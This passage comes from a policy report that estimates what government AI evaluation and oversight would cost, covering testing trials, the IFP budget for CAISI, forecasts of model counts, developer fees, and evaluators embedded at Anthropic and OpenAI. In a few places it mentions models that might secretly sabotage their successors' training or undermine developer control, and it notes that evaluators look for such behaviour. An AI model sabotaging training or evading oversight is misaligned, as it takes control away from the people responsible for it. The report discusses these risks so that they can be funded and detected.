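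Model usage accounted for very little of the trial's cost. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens during the trial. Even if all 77 people in the AI group had used that many, at $25 per million tokens, the bill would have been about $2,700, or 0.1 per cent of the published cost.

A conclusive trial could cost much more. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger sample would have raised that chance, but it would also have required more wages, supplies and laboratory space.

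METR suggests running such trials every six months, partly because developers released four new frontier models during this one. Two a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, more than a third of CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026. METR argues that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. That is true for testing whether AI in general helps, but to measure how much each model helps, a regulator would need a separate group of participants for each one.

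Industry can share the cost with taxpayers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund this trial, and METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for later ones.

Computer-based studies are simpler to run and avoid the expense of a laboratory, but they can't show whether someone could carry out the physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices. Ten did written and multiple-choice work over two months, and 47 did longer coding tasks.

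### Why better models cost more to test

Timing human experts on evaluation tasks costs more as models complete longer tasks, because the experts must be paid for the whole attempt. METR measures how long a task takes a human, and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the leading result as about 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. If a regulator paid three experts $100 an hour to attempt 50 tasks each, the total would be $10,000 for 40-minute tasks and $180,000 for 12-hour tasks.

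A test with too few long tasks gives an imprecise estimate of the length of tasks a model can complete. The trade publication R&D World reported that METR estimated this length at 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol after discarding some attempts, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this a robust measurement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. To narrow the range, evaluators would need more tasks that take people several weeks. Timing three experts on each of 50 tasks lasting 71 hours would cost over $1 million.

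Finding a model's best performance also takes more runs than measuring a single score. Evaluators can't assume that the highest reasoning setting is best, because HAL found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If they tried every combination of three scaffolds and three reasoning settings on the long agent tasks in the earlier example, the model cost would rise from $10,400 to about $93,000. Staff time would rise much less because software would run the extra attempts, so compute could then cost more than staff.

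Rare behaviour is even more expensive to find. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At $20.75 an attempt, testing one scenario costs about $62,000.

Tests also need replacing once models beat them, which METR observes happens within months for most biology benchmarks. A $400,000 question set costs $100,000 a year if it remains useful for four years, but $800,000 a year if it has to be replaced every six months. IFP assumes that tests last much longer than six months, so its estimate would be too low if many had to be replaced that often.

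Epoch AI's research test became less useful before Owen and Bye had published the results, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while they were working on it and both models seemed to have been exposed to the paper containing the answer. Epoch AI can reuse the experimental setup, but to test each new generation for originality it will need a paper that those models have not been exposed to.

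### Cheaper models, automated grading and shorter tests

The price of any given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history, according to an Epoch AI report summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Opus 4.7 costs a third as much. At Opus 4.7's price, the $20,000 run that HAL skipped would cost about $6,700 for the same number of tokens.

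Falling prices help a regulator of frontier AI less than they help most buyers, because it has to test the newest models, which are often the most expensive. Better models may also use more tokens. On six of HAL's nine benchmarks, models that used more tokens tended to score higher. Falling prices help more with repeat tests of older models and with work that a cheap model can do, such as grading.

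Automated grading already saves a lot of labour. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how agents adapt, used a cheap model to grade answers, and the more than 10,000 checks in a full run cost less than $50. A person spending a minute on each would need about 21 working days, at a cost of roughly $33,000. Long transcripts are harder to judge than short answers. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search 1,634 transcripts for shortcuts and mistakes, but they also read a sample themselves to check its accuracy.

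Running fewer tasks also saves money. Ndzomga found that removing 44 to 70 per cent of a benchmark's tasks left the ranking of agents nearly unchanged. His method keeps the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents passed, since these best separate strong agents from weak ones.

Shortened tests are useful for leaderboards but risky for safety testing. A regulator usually needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous, not how it ranks against other models, and Ndzomga found that shortened tests predicted actual scores much less reliably than rankings. His method also removes the hardest tasks, where a new and dangerous ability may appear first. A regulator could use the shortened test for routine checks on minor updates and the full test for major releases.

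EarlyEval shortens each attempt instead of the task list. Its software predicts whether an agent will succeed from its first steps, then stops the attempt. On three benchmarks, this greatly reduced token use while largely preserving the agents' scores. The method is less suitable for cyber tests, where an agent might fail for hours and then find a way in, because stopping early would miss the successes evaluators are looking for.

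### Buying, borrowing or owning compute

The simplest way to get compute is to pay the developer for each token. The regulator can start immediately, use the same model as the public and stop when it has finished. Subscriptions can be much cheaper. FutureSim tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic through plans that cost about $220 a month each, and suggests that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. But a public body could not safely plan a year's work around a subscription, because the provider could change the price or the usage limits.

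Evaluators also need to protect their paid access to models. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. Two months later, other attempts to get into its systems failed. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. A regulator would be a more attractive target if it held developers' secrets.

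Developers sometimes give evaluators free access, which may be the only way to test a model before release. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, neither of which a regulator could have bought on the open market.

The disadvantage of free access is that the developer can limit the amount of testing or withdraw its help. A regulator with free credits for only three attempts per task may miss an ability that would appear on the tenth. It would be safer to budget for tokens at list price and treat any free access as a saving. The long agent tasks in the earlier example would cost only $10,400 per model, and the regulator could continue testing if the developer objected.

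A regulator can run open-weight models on hardware it rents or owns. Renting eight GPUs for a year costs about $140,000 at $2 an hour each, and the largest models may need more than eight. The same money would pay for about 2,800 FutureSim runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro through an outside provider, at $50 a run. A regulator that owned its GPUs might pay less per hour, but it would pay for them even when they were idle. It would also need someone to maintain them, and by IFP's figure one full-time engineer would cost more than twice as much as renting the eight GPUs.

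Owning hardware is therefore hard to justify on price unless a regulator runs tests almost constantly. The stronger reasons to own it are control and secrecy. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed a model's version without telling customers, which makes it impossible to repeat a test exactly. A regulator with its own copy of the model knows which version it is testing. It can also retrain the model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and keep questions about weapons on its own computers.

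## Estimates built up from tasks and staff

Turning the price of a single test into a budget requires deciding how many tests a public body should run and what else it should do. The most detailed public attempt to make those decisions is the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate for CAISI. Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis produced it in May 2026, according to *IFP Update* (2026), soon after Mythos and GPT-5.5 had shown how far models had advanced at cyberattacks.

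Weinbaum and Tellis started with the tasks set out for CAISI in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the centre's new mandate. They sorted the tasks into four groups and assigned staff to each, after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in bodies such as UK AISI. They estimated that a limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year and one able to do everything in the plan would cost $84 million. The plan only recommends these tasks, so CAISI could legally do fewer.

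### What the two versions would do

The limited CAISI would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and help with biological weapons. It would also do basic research on AI in other countries, hold two meetings a year with outside groups and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would have too few staff to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or to help developers protect their technology from theft.

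The equipped CAISI would do all of this work, with larger teams and more frequent tests. It would also help set up a centre where banks, utilities and other companies could report attacks that used AI. The first two columns below are IFP's figures for the equipped version. The third is each amount divided by $351,360, the $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8.

| Task group | Annual cost | Implied staff |
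|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0m** | **148** |

All four amounts match the cost of a whole number of employees. Random amounts would do so less than 1 per cent of the time, so the task groups almost certainly contain only staff costs.

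Nearly half of the money is for developing evaluations and standards, but IFP assigns few people to general capability tests because companies already do them well. Its $84 million total leaves out the help it expects from other agencies with weapons tests, so the full plan could cost the government more.

### Rebuilding the $84 million

The four groups account for all but $32 million of IFP's $84 million total. IFP puts the details in a linked spreadsheet, but the percentages in its text are enough to reconstruct the total. It adds 10 per cent to staff costs for other overheads, then increases the combined sum by 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for compute. These additions multiply staff costs by 1.298 (1.10 × 1.18), so the total implies staff costs of about $65 million, or 184 people.

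A later IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), confirms that IFP had recommended 184 staff along with the $84 million budget. The table rebuilds the estimate from that staff number.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the four task groups | 148 × $351,360 | $52.00m |
| Leadership, operations, briefing and support staff | 36 × $351,360 | $12.65m |
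| **All staff** | **184 × $351,360** | **$64.65m** |
| Other overheads | 10% of $64.65m | $6.47m |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of $71.12m | $7.11m |
| Compute | 8% of $71.12m | $5.69m |
| **Total** | | **$83.92m** |

The gap of almost $13 million between the cost of the task groups and the full staff cost is therefore the pay and overheads of 36 more people. That is more people than IFP's stated method seems to allow. IFP says it used a ratio of six to ten technical employees per support employee, which would mean 15 to 25 support staff for the 148 people in the task groups. It may have applied the ratio separately to more than one kind of support team. With only 15 to 25 support staff, the total would be $74 million to $79 million.

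The 10 per cent for other overheads may also count the same costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier should already cover benefits, equipment and administration. If it does, removing it would lower the total to $76 million.

The same formula gives about 57 staff and $1.8 million of compute for the limited CAISI. The President's 2027 request of $27 million would pay for a similar number of staff. It would cover 52 to 57 people at $470,000 to $520,000 per FTE, the likely cost of CAISI's expansion after its first year. The House bill's $20 million a year would not cover even the limited version.

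### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption in IFP's formula at a time. The lower cost per employee comes from the Congressional Budget Office (2024), or CBO, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. It expected a NIST employee working on voluntary AI guidelines to cost $270,000 in 2025. The higher cost assumes an average salary of $250,000, again multiplied by 1.8. The two alternative headcounts are those of the limited CAISI and of UK AISI in August 2025.

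| Assumption changed | New value | Total | Change from $84m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 57 | $26m | −$58m |
| Staff | 250 | $114m | +$30m |
| All-in cost per FTE | $270,000 | $64m | −$19m |
| All-in cost per FTE | $450,000 | $107m | +$24m |
| Compute | 20% | $92m | +$9m |
| Compute | 40% | $107m | +$23m |

Headcount matters most because it is much more uncertain than the cost of each employee. A 10 per cent change in either changes the estimate by about $8.4 million, but headcount depends on which tasks the centre takes on. Public bodies publish salaries, so an estimate of the cost per employee is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of three.

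A 10 per cent error in the compute budget changes the total by only $0.6 million, so compute becomes important only if the centre needs several times as much as IFP allows. The formula is a poor way to estimate that need because it sets compute as a percentage of staff costs. Raising the cost of each employee to $450,000 raises the compute budget from $5.7 million to $7.3 million, although running a model costs the same as before.

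The errors could also add up. The total would be $20 million with 57 staff at $270,000 each and 8 per cent for compute, but $186 million with 250 staff at $450,000 each and 40 per cent for compute.

### Checking the estimate against actual spending

IFP's equipped CAISI would cost about $456,000 per employee, including compute and contracts. UK AISI's 2025/26 budget is roughly $350,000 per employee, and at that rate 184 people would cost $64 million. They would cost $86 million to $96 million at the longer-term rate implied by CAISI's own request, and $126 million at NIST's 2026 spending of $683,000 per FTE across its whole AI programme. IFP's cost per employee is reasonable because it falls within the range of these rates.

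These comparisons can't show whether the centre needs 184 people. IFP looked at UK AISI's staffing when choosing its own figure, so any similarity between the two is partly due to that. Pour Demain's proposal of 160 supervisors for the EU is close to 184, but they would do a different job.

IFP's mix of staff is harder to defend, because 36 support staff could easily be too few. IFP describes its ratio of technical to support staff as in line with UK AISI's, but UK AISI had about 160 non-technical employees and 90 technical ones in August 2025. Part of the difference is in how staff are classified, since the 29 people in IFP's fourth group would do policy and liaison work that UK AISI would probably count as non-technical. If the 119 people in the other three groups were all technical and CAISI had UK AISI's ratio, CAISI would need about 330 staff and $151 million a year. That is surely too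 many staff, because some of UK AISI's non-technical employees run grant programmes and NIST's central offices would do much of CAISI's administration.

The set of 50 long agent tasks priced in the previous section costs about $11,400 per model in tokens and infrastructure. With its compute budget of $5.7 million, CAISI could test 25 models a year on 20 sets of that size, or 500 tests in total. It could afford only about 60 tests if it tried nine combinations of scaffold and reasoning setting each time, as evaluators might when looking for a model's best performance.

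Testing whether a model can do AI research would cost much more than the ordinary tests. Ten attempts at the largest of OpenRSI's sample tasks cost about $417,000, so testing 25 models would cost $10.4 million. Adding this to the ordinary tests would bring compute to about $16 million, or 23 per cent of staff and overhead costs. For a centre that runs these tests, 20 per cent of those costs is a better assumption for compute than 8 per cent, unless developers provide free access or the centre runs the expensive tests on only a few models.

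The $7.1 million for contracts and grants is also tight. Two laboratory trials a year like the one with 153 novices would cost $3.8 million, and a new set of biology questions on the scale of LAB-Bench would cost $2.9 million. That would leave about $0.4 million for all other contracts, including cyber tests.

IFP expects test builders to move on to running tests, but if models keep beating the tests, the 70 people in the development group will have to keep building new ones. Doubling the team that monitors progress and runs evaluations would then require 39 new employees and bring the total to about $102 million.

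The estimate also leaves out most of what a regulator does. CAISI can't compel developers to cooperate, so none of IFP's tasks involves inspecting a company or taking it to court. The AI Office has about 35 people in its regulation and compliance unit. Adding a unit of that size at IFP's full cost per employee would raise the estimate by $16 million, to about $100 million.

In a later IFP proposal, from August 2026, Fist and colleagues called the $84 million a "minimum bar" and recommended that CAISI also place staff inside frontier AI companies, coordinate outside evaluators and help pay for the companies' safety research. They also wanted CAISI and industry to jointly lead a consortium to develop technology for verifying what AI developers are doing. Placing four people at each of six developers would alone cost about $11 million a year. They wrote that managing a response to automated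 AI research would probably take "substantially greater capacity and resources", but didn't estimate how much.

### The $850 million comparison

IFP also claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it spent the same share of its total government budget as the UK spends on UK AISI. By that comparison $84 million looks modest, but the result depends on how the government budget is defined, and the usual definitions give a figure much lower than $850 million.

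The table starts from UK AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million (about $88 million) and scales it up to the US by public spending, size of economy and population. It uses rounded figures for 2025. UK public spending is £1.35 trillion, compared with $7 trillion for the US federal government and $11 trillion for all levels of American government. The UK economy is about $4 trillion and the US economy about $30 trillion, and their populations are 69 million and 340 million.

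| What the US matches | US figure as a multiple of the UK's | Equivalent CAISI budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per frontier model, for the same models | 1 | $88m |
| Share of government spending (US federal only) | 3.9 | $340m |
| Spending per resident | 4.9 | $430m |
| Share of government spending (all levels) | 6.1 | $540m |
| Share of the economy | 7.5 | $660m |
| IFP's claim | 9.7 | $850m |

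UK public spending would have to be only about £540 billion for these figures to give $850 million. That is close to what British departments spend on day-to-day services, excluding state pensions, debt interest and investment. IFP may have compared this narrower British total with all US federal spending, which includes pensions and interest. The British total in the table also covers local councils, so the fairest comparison is with all levels of American government, which gives $540 million.

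If UK AISI's budget, the starting figure, rises to £100 million a year, every amount in the table except IFP's will go up by about half.

More fundamentally, the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the country testing it. UK AISI and CAISI examine many of the same models, and a cyber test takes as many engineers in London as in Washington. If an institute needed the same share of public spending in every country, a country with a twentieth of the UK's public spending would need only £3.3 million a year. That would pay for about 12 people at UK AISI's cost per head, far too few to test frontier models thoroughly.

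Some of the work does grow with the size of the country. A larger government has more agencies that need advice, and a larger economy has more companies that might report an incident. The United States also has most of the frontier developers, so an American regulator would have more companies to supervise in person. These tasks might justify a budget several times UK AISI's, but anyone estimating that budget would have to list the tasks and assign staff to them, as IFP did for its $84 million estimate.

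IFP also points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and less than the Department of War spends in an hour. These comparisons show that the United States can easily afford the money, but they aren't evidence that CAISI needs it.

### Official estimates and other proposals

Official cost estimates for AI oversight are scarce. S. 3312, a Senate bill from 2024, would have come fairly close to creating a federal AI regulator. Developers and users of certain AI systems would have had to report to the Commerce Department and meet its testing standards, and some could have faced fines. Four months after the Senate commerce committee approved the bill, the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) still listed the agency spending it would require as "not estimated". The office also couldn't tell whether the cost to companies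 would pass $200 million a year, because the Commerce Department had not yet written the standards. Without those standards, the regulator's own cost would have been hard to estimate too.

A House bill from the same year would have created an AI centre at NIST. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate its spending either. The only figure was the $10 million that the bill would have authorised, according to a summary of the office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

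The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has also estimated the cost of narrower tasks, such as writing voluntary guidelines for AI systems, which would take one NIST employee at $270,000. A 2026 bill on the theft of American AI models would have federal agencies identify foreign organisations that copy the models and share warnings with the models' owners. The CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that this would take five full-time employees and cost $7 million a year in total. That is $1.4 million per employee, about five times the cost of the NIST employee, presumably because most of the money would go on the online platforms for sharing warnings. Multiplying five employees by an ordinary all-in cost per employee would have missed most of the bill's cost.

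The most relevant official estimate of what a frontier AI regulator would cost is for a proposed California commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost the state "tens of millions of dollars annually", mostly paid from fees, assessments and penalties. At IFP's full cost per employee, $20 million a year would pay for 44 people and $90 million for 197, so the estimate is consistent with anything from a small team to an agency bigger than the equipped CAISI.

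California's justice department gave a more exact estimate for a smaller job, building up its own expertise in AI. It expected to need 28 staff, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill proposing the work. The cost, including outside consultants, would be $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that ($250,000 per staff member).

Think tanks have mostly proposed budgets for CAISI or NIST. In January 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) urged Congress to provide the additional $47.7 million that NIST had requested for AI research, standards and testing. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, recommended $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI. Fist and colleagues report this figure, citing Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a wider set of proposals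 on hiring AI specialists, using AI in government and preparing for AI's effects.

| Proposal | Main work | Annual cost | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI guidelines, 2024 | Writing and updating guidance | $0.27m | Congressional Budget Office |
| Model theft bill, 2026 | Sharing warnings and reporting to Congress | $7m | Congressional Budget Office |
| California justice department | Legal and technical expertise in AI | $7m | The department itself |
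| NIST AI centre, 2024 | Running a centre and a consortium | $10m authorised in total | The bill's authors |
| Limited CAISI | Basic testing and standards | $26m | Institute for Progress |
| Increase for NIST, 2025 | AI research, standards and testing across NIST | $47.7m on top of existing funds | NIST, with support from Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| California AI commission | Overseeing certain frontier companies | Tens of millions of dollars | California Legislative Analyst's Office |
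| Equipped CAISI | Everything the AI Action Plan asks of it | $84m | Institute for Progress |
| Larger CAISI | AI readiness across government | $50m–$100m | America First Policy Institute |
| S. 3312, 2024 | Mandatory reports, testing standards and fines | Not estimated | Congressional Budget Office |

The think tanks in the table were all arguing for more money when they published their figures, which gave them a reason to include more tasks and larger teams. They also read each other's work, so the similarity between $84 million and the America First Policy Institute's range is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The two legislative offices are neutral, but they have given precise figures only for small tasks. An agency that estimates its own costs, like California's justice department, may also benefit from a high estimate.

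Several proposals would move work out of the regulator's budget. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, private organisations would audit frontier developers under licence and CAISI would analyse their reports. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. SB 1047, an older California bill, would also have relied on outside auditors, with a new Division of Frontier Models to oversee the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a separate federally funded laboratory that would work alongside CAISI. If the laboratory took over some of CAISI's research, the centre's budget would shrink but total public spending might not.

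Other bills would add to the work. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to set national rules for frontier models, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Fist and colleagues explain that developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. IFP finished its $84 million estimate two months before the bill was introduced, so it doesn't include staff to read these reports or follow them up.

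The estimates agree much more closely on the cost of an employee than on how many employees a public body needs. California's justice department puts the cost of one person at $250,000, CBO's guidelines estimate at $270,000 and IFP at $351,360. But the department wanted 28 people for all its AI work, while IFP would assign 29 just to sharing CAISI's findings, working on international standards and handling relations with industry.

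## Forecasts of workload and proposals to make developers pay

A budget that suits ten models a year may be far too small for fifty. A government setting a budget needs to know how many models the law will cover, how many tests each one needs and how often evaluators must repeat them after an update. It also has to decide whether to oversee models that companies use only internally, which a count of releases would miss.

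### How many models the law will cover

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90 per cent confidence that 103 to 306 released models will have passed this threshold by the end of 2028. The table shows their median forecasts, with the ranges in brackets. The last column uses 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

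| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These forecasts are running totals, so a regulator that tests each model once, on release, should plan for the yearly increase. For the EU threshold, the median forecasts put that increase at about 32 models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

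Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the use of AI compute is growing. They averaged two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3 times a year, giving the lower one three times as much weight, to get about 4.1. They assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would be used to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute.

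Much of the uncertainty is about what share of a year's training compute the largest model takes. Developers can train at most two models of that size if each takes half, and at most twenty if each takes 5 per cent.

The method's ranges contained the true counts for every year from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test of the forecast because Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to data from those years, though they treat the result as considerable evidence.

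Later counts have so far agreed with the forecast. Epoch AI found 24 models above the EU threshold at the end of 2024, one more than the forecast's median. By mid-April 2025 it had counted 30, six of them released in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median of 45 but within its range.

Early counts also tend to be too low, because it takes time to estimate how much compute a developer used. In December 2023, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) listed two models above 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning later used data that showed four by the end of that year.

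The AI Office's workload could still differ from the forecast. The Act doesn't apply to models that developers offer only outside the EU, and it may not cover image and video generators. But it may cover companies that modify someone else's model, and the forecast leaves those companies out. The Commission can also change the threshold.

A law could instead cover models within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far. The median forecast is then 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, about as many as UK AISI tested each year up to 2025. The 90 per cent range for 2028 is still wide, at 7 to 35. This moving threshold would keep the workload stable, but a model would no longer be covered once bigger ones appeared, even if it was as dangerous as before.

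Both kinds of threshold depend on training compute being a good guide to what a model can do. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) point out in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that reasoning models have complicated that link by doing more of their computing when they answer a question.

### The annual cost of 10, 50 and 200 models

IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI includes both fixed and per-model costs. Subtracting $13.7 million for the team that runs evaluations and $5.7 million for compute leaves about $65 million. The centre would spend most of that on building tests, writing standards and running the organisation even if nobody released a model.

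If the evaluation team tested 25 models a year, testing each one would cost about $0.8 million in staff and compute. If each model also had two major updates a year and evaluators repeated a quarter of the tests after each update, as assumed in the table, the cost would rise to $1.2 million per model.

| Models a year | Fixed costs | Per-model costs | Total | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
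| 10 | $65m | $12m | $77m | $7.7m |
| 50 | $65m | $60m | $125m | $2.5m |
| 200 | $65m | $240m | $305m | $1.5m |

Going from 10 models to 50 raises the total cost by only about 60 per cent, because most of the cost at 10 models is fixed. Going from 50 to 200 more than doubles it. The estimate for 200 models is probably too low, since a regulator testing that many would need about 470 evaluators, more than four times UK AISI's technical staff, and more managers and office space to support them.

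A sensible regulator would fully test only some of the 200 models. It could test the 20 most capable and have one person spend about six weeks reviewing the documents for each of the others, which would cost roughly $50,000 per model. The total would be $98 million. However, staff might assign a risky model to the group that gets only a document review.

The rule on retesting can affect the cost as much as the number of models does. If developers updated their models every month and each update required a quarter of the tests, 50 models would cost $225 million a year instead of $125 million. A regulator therefore needs a clear definition of a major update and should expect developers to argue that their updates are minor.

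### Counting developers instead of models

Some of the most serious risks may arise before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model in internal use that tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that evaluators who see only the finished model can't detect such sabotage or judge whether the company's monitoring would have caught it.

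Kumar and Manning forecast only released models, so this work would add to the costs in the table. The work is also hard to count by model, because a company may use many versions internally and replace them within weeks.

Examining the company is easier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR carried out a month-long assessment organised by company, with access to the raw reasoning of four developers' internal models. It intends to repeat the exercise.

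A law that covered developers could work the same way. Suppose a regulator assigned ten supervisors to each of six developers and fully tested two models from each every year. This would cost about $5.9 million per developer, or about $100 million in total with fixed costs. If a developer released five extra models, the cost would not automatically rise, because the supervisors could choose which ones to test.

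Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train models at the largest scale, and under these assumptions regulating ten developers would cost $124 million. A rule based on a company's spending could also miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply.

### Fees, private evaluators and an industry body

Governments can have developers pay for this work in several ways, which differ in who controls what the public learns. The last two rows of the table describe arrangements that began in 2026.

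| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls publication | Public staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees on developers | Developers | The regulator | The whole regulator |
| Licensed private evaluators | Usually the developer being evaluated | Depends on the law and the contract | Staff to license evaluators, read reports and repeat some tests |
| Industry-run body | Member companies | The body, within rules set by government | Staff to supervise the body |
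| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic provides workspace and equipment | METR, though Anthropic can require some redactions | Staff to read the full findings and act on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce pays its staff, OpenAI pays for compute and workspace | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | Staff to read the full findings and act on them |

Fees are the simplest option because developers pay and the regulator still does the work. California's proposed AI commission would get most of its money from fees. If six developers equally shared the $125 million annual cost of overseeing 50 models, each would pay about $21 million. That may be trivial for Google but a serious burden for a new company.

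A charge of $2.5 million per model would be fairer to small developers. It would be about 0.5 per cent of the €457 million that The Future Society estimated was invested in GPT-4. But it would give developers another reason to describe a new model as an update. A fee based on compute spending would avoid both problems, though the regulator would have to check the developers' accounts.

Licensed private evaluators would take over some of the work. Two American proposals from 2026 differ on whether to use them. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act relies on licensed auditors, who would check developers before the government saw anything. The FRONTIER Act relies on developers' own reports to the Commerce Department, so officials who received only a developer's summary would have to judge its accuracy themselves.

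Private evaluation saves the public little money when there are few models. Suppose private firms did all the testing, while the regulator still paid its fixed costs, hired ten people to license and inspect the firms, and repeated one evaluation in ten. The public bill would fall from $125 million to about $75 million with 50 models, but only from $77 million to about $70 million with 10.

Letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators also creates a conflict of interest, since an evaluator known for harsh reports may lose customers. The regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

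Others have proposed a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body like FINRA that would write and enforce rules for AI developers. It could pay industry salaries and avoid government hiring rules, which would help it recruit staff. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can easily control it, but a body with six members would depend on each of them for a large part of its budget. Any member could therefore put real pressure on the body by threatening to leave, unless the law made membership compulsory. The government would also need enough technical staff to notice if the body had become too lenient.

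### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, several AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

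Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company. Anthropic works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to protect information that could help its competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas a public official with a legal right to the full report could check it.

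OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They have different jobs:

- Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI.
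- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

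OpenAI keeps considerable control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

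OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

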